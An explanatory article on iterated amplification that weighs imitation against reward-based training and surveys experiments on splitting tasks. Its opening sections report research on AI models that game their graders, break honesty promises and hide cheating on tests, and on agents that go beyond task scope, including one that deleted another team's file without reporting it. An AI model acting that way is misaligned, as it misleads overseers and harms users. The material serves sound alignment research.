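The value of imitation also depends on how badly the alternative behaves, and researchers now have evidence about that. One concern is reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, meaning whatever process scores its work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows its users' intentions as long as the grader rewards what users want.

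To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. If beliefs about the grader had no influence, the two copies would break the promise equally often.

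The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during the run, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training, so these figures do not describe a product that OpenAI released. But they suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking as a side effect.

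Reinforcement learning makes a habit more common when the attempts that show it score better than average, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Working out what the grader rewards helps in many environments, so Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen that habit. Imitation strengthens a habit only until it is as common as it is in the human demonstrations. For example, if the demonstrators try to please a grader in 5% of cases, a good imitator will also do so in about 5% of cases, and more training will not raise that rate.

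Reward-seeking may also be hard to remove. Developers can usually fix a bad proxy by adding training examples in which the proxy and the real goal lead to different behavior. But training can reward only what the grader approves of, so a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's approval gets full reward on the new examples too.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This small replication on a different model suggests that the details of training matter, though it does not overturn the o3 result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures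 make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait directly.

These findings are also relevant to iterated amplification. If X trains on the team's grades instead of copying its answers, X could become a reward-seeker with the team as its grader. A team may be harder to fool than one person, but X would still get higher grades by fooling it.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

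Tests of current models show how much the results of training can vary. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

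OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. But rates also vary widely within a company. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

Højmark and colleagues note that the leading labs have been massively scaling up reinforcement learning. If rewarding results alone determined how often a model cheats, models from those labs should not differ this much. Other choices must matter a great deal, probably including how easily a model could fool the graders during training and what further alignment training it received. Ability may also matter, since an agent that can do a task properly has less to gain from cheating.

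The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view after testing five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI attributed the cheating largely to developers' training techniques, including alignment training, and not to capability alone. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in these tests, but newer OpenAI models did better in Gray Swan's, so neither company seems consistently ahead.

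Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve alignment. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its results on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including on subjects the training had not covered. The effect was much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

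A low cheating rate is still weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In the o3 experiment, when the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke 9% of its promises and the early version broke 24%, even though the late version had the stronger tendency to seek reward. A stronger reward-seeker can therefore look more honest on a test that it expects to reward honesty. An aligned model would score GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, but a reward-seeker that expects graders to punish cheating could score the same.

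Given Gray Swan's rates, it is hard to argue that training on results always produces a badly behaved model, but the rates don't measure how much safer an imitator would be. To measure that, researchers could train two copies of one base model, one by imitation and one on results, until both were equally capable. They could then change each copy's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. The comparison would be informative only up to the level of ability the imitator can reach.

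## What is lost when thinking is cut into small pieces?

A team of perfect imitators can be worse at a task than any one of the people it imitates, because some skills work only on a whole problem, and nobody sees the whole problem in a team that splits everything. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that workers who see large pieces can use all their skill, but a cleverly written input can corrupt them. Giving them only small pieces makes them easier to protect, he argued, but they lose whatever people know how to do and cannot explain.

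### A sentence that nobody reads whole

Wei Dai gives translation as an example. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano explains the difficulty: a translator has learned from many examples, but may be able to access that knowledge only by translating something.

The French sentence "L'avocat est mûr" can mean that the avocado is ripe or that the lawyer is mature. A bilingual reader will usually think of the avocado at once. Suppose H gives each word to a different worker. One reports that *avocat* means avocado or lawyer, another reports that *mûr* means ripe or mature, and a third works out that two of the four combinations make sense. H could then choose between those two by asking which meaning is more common. But H has to realise that this question is needed, while a good reader makes many such choices in every paragraph without noticing them.

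Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to split the task anyway, letting the quality of translation fall. After enough rounds of amplification, the team may know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary.

He does this to make the team harder to corrupt than its members. Extra copies of the same person would not help, because an argument that persuades one copy to commit sabotage will probably persuade the others too. He would feel "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10⁸ messages contains no attack, but "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰.

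A small team could check the lower number. Ten people who each write a message every 30 seconds during working hours produce about two million messages a year. Christiano expects people who are looking for a harmful message to find one 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by writing at random. If they find one 50 times as often, their two million attempts are equivalent to 100 million random ones.

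In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders worked out how much a worker could see under each limit.

| What the worker sees | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
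| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Christiano's security argument also requires each piece to leave out information about the original question. He defines the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a random but well-meaning way of choosing questions would produce Q. A subquestion is simpler than the original if many questions could have led to it. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If H splits each question into 16, the argument works as long as no possible original accounts for more than 1/32 of the probability. Since 32 is 2⁵, each piece has to discard about five bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano was sure a better definition existed, but any version of the argument needs pieces that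 reveal little about the whole. A worker often needs that context to do the job well.

### Literal-minded helpers

Wei Dai thinks the same loss makes the team less helpful. A person who receives a request draws on what they know about the user, a sense of what the words probably mean, and a judgement about how to balance the user's wishes against the user's deeper values. Few people could explain how they do any of this, so a team that works in small pieces would tend to take requests too literally and might not notice when one is ambiguous. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank without knowing that the user would think this wrong.

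Christiano considers the bank robbery a failure of competence, because the AI is still trying to help. He expects even a moderately competent system to avoid such an obvious mistake. It would be a failure of alignment if the AI hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. If he is right, cutting thinking into small pieces mainly makes the system less capable, and the user can correct its mistakes. But this holds only while the team knows enough to recognise a correction and leave the user in control, and Wei Dai expects it to lose that knowledge.

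Saunders suspected that a system built from large pieces would be competent but its intentions might go wrong, while one built from small pieces would be well-intentioned but not competent enough to produce good results. He did not know whether any size in between would make a system sufficiently competent and well-intentioned.

### Can the team learn what it has lost?

Christiano expects the team to recover some skills from outside. It could learn when to consult a human translator, as it might learn to use any other source of information, and store what it finds out. Wei Dai replied that the same dilemma then applies to consulting the translator. If the team asks about whole documents, a document might corrupt the translator, who would then teach the team something harmful. If it asks only about fragments, it doesn't get the skill. He also asked what the team would add, since a developer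 could use ordinary machine learning to learn from translators directly. Christiano conceded that the trade-off remains but thought it useful to separate it from the problem of training the agent.

Christiano's other reply is that he is trying to match reinforcement learning, not systems that copy human experts. A reinforcement learner starts with a simple learning rule instead of a translator's skill. He argues in *Prize for probable problems* that if such an agent can learn to be creative, amplification can also learn creativity from a small core of simple steps. By that standard, amplification could succeed even if it translated worse than the people who trained it.

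This reply depends on whether a small core is enough. With only 10⁸ possible inputs, a developer could record a person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. Saunders concludes that if we doubt that a vast number of look-ups in such a table could perform a task, we should also doubt that a team working in pieces this small could. People would have to work out how to reason explicitly before the AI could learn from them. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that its core will be one researchers understand explicitly and a 50% chance that it will be a messy one learned from people.

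Christiano offered some evidence from vision, a skill that people find just as hard to explain as translation. In a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture the judge cannot see. For example, one says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. After three rounds of the game, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that a team could classify pictures by following the same chain of claims up from the pixels.

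The game is easier than the team's task, however, because both debaters have seen the whole picture and the judge has to follow only the one chain of claims they dispute. A team that starts from the pixels doesn't know to look for an ear, so it has to find the useful claims as well as check them.

### The street with 288 houses

Finding ideas is also the difficulty with creative insight. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) considers the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for solving problems in sudden flashes. In one puzzle, the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. What are n and x?

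A team could solve this in small pieces. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1) ÷ 2, so 451 workers could each take one value of n and check whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. Only n = 288 works, which gives x = 204. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction nested within fractions, which gave the solution for every such street, whatever its length. He explained that he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

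Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, so *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that explicit steps are good enough for checking such results, but doubts that they could have generated them. One reply to the post is that Ramanujan's thinking was not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a model that can imitate today's Fields medallists should be able to imitate him too. That may well be true of a model that imitates a medallist's work on a whole problem. But it doesn't apply to a team whose members each see ten words, because a medallist's insight is no easier to split than Ramanujan's.

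### Learning to search in stages

An insight may be the result of a long unconscious search. If so, a team with enough resources could replace the insight with an explicit search. In the search for strings of zeros and ones that Wei Dai and Saunders discussed, AlphaZero-style training limits the work by starting with short strings.

In the best case, X learns from searches of length 10 to fill in the last ten digits of any string in a single step. To search length 20, a team then tries all 1,024 possible first halves and calls X once to complete each one. If X learns length 20 just as well, a search of length 30 also takes 1,024 calls, whereas checking every string would take about a billion trials. The search behind each training example therefore stays at 1,024 calls in each round, instead of growing 1,024-fold with every ten extra digits.

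This works only if what X has learned still helps after the team has split the problem. In Wei Dai's example it doesn't, because X can tell the first digit from the question, but the team has already fixed that digit. Saunders's remedy recovers part of the benefit by having X also estimate how promising each branch is. Suppose X correctly estimates a 90% chance of a solution starting with 0. Each half of the length-20 search has 524,288 strings. A team that searches the likelier half first needs at most about 577,000 trials on average, but still needs all 1,048,576 in the worst case.

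Wei Dai then asked about a different kind of shortcut. X might have learned a procedure that takes the question and lists good guesses for the whole string. The best way to use it would be to check the guesses in order. Asking whether strings starting with 0 look promising makes little use of the procedure, and H would not know it existed.

Saunders replied that not every shortcut has to carry over, as long as enough do for the next round to go deeper. AlphaGo's move predictor did not learn everything human experts knew, but it learned enough to guide the search. A sufficiently capable X might also apply its procedure directly to longer strings, though simple reinforcement learning systems were bad at this in 2018. Saunders therefore thought there could be levels of ability at which an unaligned system can solve a problem but the aligned version cannot, until better models close the gap.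 He also worried that imperfectly learned shortcuts might lead the search towards bad solutions.

To settle the matter, he suggested looking for a problem that people can solve but where shortcuts that work on small cases do not work on large ones. Reversing a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input, would not count, because people cannot do that either. Christiano found it acceptable for amplification to fail wherever reinforcement learning also fails.

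A developer could also train a model to find the splits. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, which was inspired by iterated amplification, proposes using reinforcement learning to train a model to divide tasks into subtasks that a weaker model can do. The reward depends on whether the recombined answer is correct. Such a model might discover splits that H could never describe, so less would be lost by dividing the task. But the model would no longer imitate how a person splits tasks, and the proposal leaves open whether a system is aligned as a whole when its subtasks are aligned.

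### Workers who learn algebra by evening

Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about time in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's answers. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each simulated worker would live for one day, because developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday analogy that would explain the method well enough for someone to design with it.

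The workers could leave notes for one another. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a sequence in which each worker receives the problem, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of turns left. This allows a lot of thinking and revising, but each worker must be able to read and write the notes in the time available. If calculus takes a month to learn from the best possible notes and each worker has less than a month, no worker ever understands it, however long the sequence is.

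The workers could still carry out the steps of a calculation that none of them understands. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce Chinese answers. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot use Chinese to order the food they like. By the same reasoning, workers who do not understand an invention cannot tell whether the team is using it for good or ill, so their good intentions have no effect on how it is used.

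Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole. His case for safety depends on building the team without introducing any harmful optimisation, and he thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can split intellectual work. He believed a team could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

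Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo, because amplification has no outside check like the rules of Go. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs longer. A second network learns to jump to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, and the first then continues from there. If the original network's play would stop improving after a while, this procedure stops improving too, and nothing outside it can show which moves are better.

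Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time to think. In his view, the limit is where human reflection stops making progress, which could be very high. Yudkowsky's example of the one-day workers suggests that a team might stop making progress much earlier than a single person who could keep thinking.

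Yudkowsky also challenged the use of imitation, arguing that copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, would be easier than building one whose games scholars could not tell from his. An AI that could copy people well enough for the plan might therefore arrive after other dangerous systems. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said his plan did not rely on it.

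### Why companies are bad at this

Companies split intellectual work every day, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks their record is discouraging. A product designer knows what customers need and an engineer knows how the code works, but in his experience a designer who can also program does far better than a designer and an engineer working together. He also expects a business owner who knows contract law to do much better than one who hires a lawyer. A general solution to this problem would be worth a lot of money, and he sees no sign that anyone has found one.

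Good solutions often involve more than one piece of a problem. On an engineering project, the best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, which a laser specialist may never consider. Ten engineers deal with this by explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the project. Replacing them with a hundred engineers who each have a tenth of the time would leave nobody with that understanding.

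Wentworth also worries that the person at the top of a large tree might receive whatever messages people found hardest to ignore, even though everyone was trying to help. Suppose that one worker in 10,000 ignores the question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. In a tree of a million people, about 100 workers would send such a message. Most of these messages would go no further, but at each level workers would pass on the most gripping ones.

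Wei Dai had doubts about amplification, but he did not think companies were good evidence against it. Employees have different interests, and each has a reason to claim credit and shift blame. Economic theories of why firms are inefficient depend heavily on such conflicts, and most of the predicted inefficiency disappears if everyone has the same goal. Copies of one model would share a goal, and they would also be cheap, so a team of them could do far more checking and coordination than a company can.

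Wentworth replied that people who share a goal still need to find out how much their choices burden one another. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people, where there was little rivalry but people had plenty of trouble coordinating. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection, even though they trusted one another to be honest. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked and charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus.

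He did accept one advantage of copies. A company has to teach a new way of working to every employee, but a developer can train one model in an elaborate procedure and then copy it. The training costs the same for ten copies or ten million. He thought if the plan depended on this advantage, researchers should make it central and test it on people.

Shared goals would remove office politics and some of the distorted reporting, but they would not solve the laser problem, because the specialist in that example doesn't know that changing the software is an option. Copies of one model have the same goals and skills, but each has only the information it read for its own piece of the task.

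### Training, running and the ceiling

Several of these arguments are about how much compute training takes. If shortcuts do not carry over from one round to the next, the compute needed for a training search can grow exponentially again. Understanding the model may also take a lot of compute. Christiano assumed that a team could fully understand any computation with some fixed multiple of the compute it used. A commenter on the Ramanujan post objected that reverse-engineering an opaque theorem prover might take far more. If the work grew with the square of the number of steps, for example, a thousand steps of reasoning would take a million steps to understand, and a million would take a trillion.

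Christiano expected that leaving the user in control at every step would require a larger tree for the same performance, but he hoped this would add hardly any computation to the distilled model. An earlier idea for making the imitators trustworthy needed far more computation, because it involved training a million different predictors and comparing their answers. Yudkowsky counted this as a millionfold slowdown. Christiano agreed that this would be fatal and had by then turned to other techniques. He considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", whereas Yudkowsky would have been interested in a scheme with a roughly twentyfold slowdown.

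The finished X answers without splitting the question, so none of the arguments shows that it must be slow. But a developer who skips distillation and runs the team directly has to make every call for each answer. With 16 subquestions per question and two levels of splitting, one answer takes 273 calls.

The arguments about translation, insight and one-day workers mainly concern the highest level that the system can reach. Wei Dai concluded that iterated amplification can be aligned if the pieces are small enough, or perform as well as the best systems if they are larger, but cannot do both. Extra computation would not remove such a limit, because if each person sees only ten words, adding more people still leaves nobody who has read the whole sentence. Wei Dai's examples show that splitting destroys particular skills, but not that the team has no other way to get the same results, as the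 competing accounts of vision and search illustrate. One problem that Christiano said could make his approach fail entirely is that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely. He believed that a method that stopped working at some level could still do a lot of good before then, but said that clear evidence of such a limit would make him far more pessimistic.

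## What happened when tasks were split among people and early models?

Thought experiments could not settle how much a team loses by splitting up its work, so researchers began measuring it in 2018, using algorithmic puzzles, groups of volunteers and early language models. The volunteer tests help separate the loss caused by splitting from the loss caused by imitation. No model imitates anyone in them, so if a group does worse than one equally skilled person working alone, splitting the task caused the difference.

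### Five puzzles and a hand-written splitter

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five problems from computer science. One concerns a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a new position. The model has to compute where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. The others include finding the shortest route between two points in a network and calculating the value of a variable that depends on a chain of other variables.

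Suppose the question is where an item lands after 13 steps. The splitter asks X where the item lands after 6 steps, then asks where an item starting from that position lands after 6 more, and looks up the last step itself. X learns to answer questions about few steps first and builds the answers for more steps from them.

The researchers found that amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 calls to the splitter (for the chain of variables) and 24,000 (for the shortest route), whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. Each training answer took three to ten calls to both X and H′, but the researchers used each answer about ten times, so the total computation per question only doubled.

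Errors accumulated because a team answering a harder question needed several subanswers to all be correct. The team was therefore slightly less accurate than X was on the easier subquestions, but in these tasks the loss was small enough for training to succeed.

But a hand-written program, not a person, split the puzzles, using a method known to work. The puzzles also divide cleanly, because the 13-step answer doesn't depend on any information that the two 6-step questions leave out. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The experiments are evidence that the training loop is stable and takes little compute once somebody has a good way to split the problem.

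### Reading tests in 90-second turns

In late 2018, Ought (2018) had people split up tasks in seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college-entrance exam. Each participant saw one small workspace and usually had 90 seconds to answer the question in it or pass subquestions on.

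Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long, so they finished only a few. This kind of overhead would make human training data expensive, but it would not slow down the finished X.

Ought came to think that the time limit made the task needlessly hard, because people worked frantically. It preferred to limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, splitting tasks seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the difficult part.

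### Forty-one programmers and one wrong line

In a second experiment in the same months, people passed work along a chain. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report that 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Every player could read the whole problem, so the relay limited each player's time but not their access to information about the problem.

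The players started 40 problems and solved four. This success rate makes the method look worse than it was. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains stopped early. Some players could not have solved such problems alone, so a failure might have had nothing to do with the splitting. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Goldhaber later said there was not much to conclude about the larger question.

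The longest chain is more informative than the average. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but they never fixed one incorrect line of code. The program had become too large for anyone to understand and debug in ten minutes.

One player recalled needing a whole turn to read a ten-page document. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Bugs are much harder to hand off this way, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the program. Yudkowsky's one-day workers would have the same difficulty with bugs.

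### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to evaluate answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons. If experts or models can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers from tiny pieces has little point. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree of subtasks. And a model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly needs to learn which imperfect attempts are better, which it can learn from judgements but not from demonstrations.

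The last reason also applies to the robot that can't stack blocks as fast as its teacher. The new design would therefore reduce the disadvantage that comes from imitation, but not the one that comes from splitting up tasks.

In Ought's new game, a judge had to answer a question about a music review but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge chose between their answers in the same way.

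These trees grew too large as well. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions in 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought then simplified the task in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. The judges had not read the review, and each assessed one step without seeing the rest. At least four people judged every step. If their combined rating of any step was too low,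 the whole argument failed.

When the judges saw only the claim, they were guessing. Their median estimate was 50%, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. The table shows how they did when they also saw evidence.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
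| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, judged in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so evidence helped. Splitting claims further into subclaims changed the result for about two of them, too few to tell whether it helped. Some judges in that version could also read up to 600 characters of text instead of 400.

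Even these figures are generous, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, accuracy was 59% or 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought's own staff also wrote the claims and picked ones that suited arguments of this size.

The individual mistakes show how splitting a task can lose context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The full review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and the opposing expert could not fit them into a short quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph made clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence in it did. Having more people judge the same step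 would not have supplied the missing context.

Ought hoped that arguments with five levels would do reliably better than those with two levels. According to the list of posts on its site, Ought later turned to forecasting, a research assistant called Elicit, and process supervision.

### GPT-3 works through its brackets

With language models, researchers could run such tests without volunteers. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets, such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. After seeing ten examples of the format, the model either wrote the answer immediately or simplified the problem one step at a time.

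| Levels of nesting | Answer at once | Step by step | Malformed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.35% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.45% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 46.25% |

Splitting improved accuracy at every level, and by a larger factor on harder sums (about four at one level and eleven at three). Padding the direct version with blank spaces to give it more processing time made it slightly worse, so the benefit came from the written steps. But a single wrong step usually spoils the answer, and at three levels nearly half of the attempts had missing or unreadable steps, often with unbalanced brackets.

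In this test, a single run of the model could see the whole sum throughout, so it did no step without context. A second version was closer to a tree of calls. One call listed the values needed to compute a function, others worked out those values, and another combined them. Accuracy was 22% at one level, 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers.

Small error rates compound in a tree. If every question splits in two and each piece of work is right 95% of the time, a tree with three levels has seven pieces, and all of them are right 70% of the time. A tree with six levels has 63 pieces, and all of them are right only 4% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each piece to 99.9% raises the larger tree's success rate to 94%. The scores of GPT-3, a model from 2020, therefore don't show how well a tree of more reliable models would do.

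EleutherAI also tried word problems with five possible answers, where guessing scores 20%. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, whether or not it had seen worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that single steps in the solutions still required large conceptual leaps. Brackets had shown where to split the earlier problems, but here GPT-3 had to find the right steps first, and splitting gave it almost no help.

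### Whole novels

The largest of these early tests used a real task, summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to do this, although the model could process only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, for context.

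People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of its summaries, and the model was trained by reinforcement learning to write the kind they preferred. They judged one piece at a time without having read the book. Training on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example, because someone would have had to read each book.

The final test in OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) used 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for human-written ones, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

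The experiment gives some evidence about each disadvantage. For imitation, Wu and colleagues kept the splitting the same and varied the training. On passages from the start of a book, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, even though a comparison took people a third as long as a demonstration. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal. Imitation therefore became a handicap only as the model improved. The reward was a person's preference between two summaries of a passage, which is a milder departure from imitation than training on final results.

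The loss in quality from splitting is harder to isolate, because no version of the model could read a whole novel. Summaries of whole books scored well below the work on any single piece, since errors from each level carried over to the next. Some errors came directly from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about mysteries, in which a detail becomes important only later, and about love or resentment that grows slowly and is too faint to mention in any one chapter summary.

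The researchers did not use distillation, which might have fixed some of these problems. One reason was that a model that summarized a whole book in one step would have needed a much larger context window.

### Letting the pieces see more

Later work on long documents often improved results by reducing the isolation of the parts. *Long Document Summarization with Top-down and Bottom-up Inference* (Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that processes text in short windows, forms a coarse picture of the whole document, and uses that picture to update its representation of each word. With 464 million parameters, it was competitive on book summaries with OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter system. The comparison used automatic scores for overlap with reference summaries, which are a weaker test than ratings from people who have read the book.

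A team can also summarise a book by taking turns to update one running summary as they read. *BooookScore* (2023) compared this method with merging separate summaries in a tree. Merging gave more coherent results but could lose detail, and the running summary improved significantly when each update covered a longer passage.

A false statement in a low-level summary can also grow as summaries are merged. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, reduced this problem by passing sentences from the original text upwards along with the summaries. On court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, versions with this extra context nearly always did better than plain merging. They also did better than giving the same Llama 3.1 model as much of the document as it could hold. A good split therefore outperformed the undivided approach, at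 least for a model that was weak at long inputs.

Many models can now take in an entire novel, but they may not use all of it well. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels and found that they gave more weight to the endings than Wikipedia's human-written summaries did. To measure this, the researchers used a model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described. They gave the model one chapter at a time because a whole novel might have triggered the failures they were studying.

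### Fifty hours against 125 years

Ought's imagined tree of a million people would do about 125 years of full-time work on one question, but Ought's seven online sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time in total, and the relay took 48. Defenders of the idea argue that nobody should expect a handful of people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they have not read, and that their failure is weak evidence about a tree thousands of times larger. They add that Ought picked tasks where success would have supported a case for safety, not tasks where failure would have refuted the hypothesis. They think a real test needs automation, either through software that reuses people's past decisions or through models that do most of the work.

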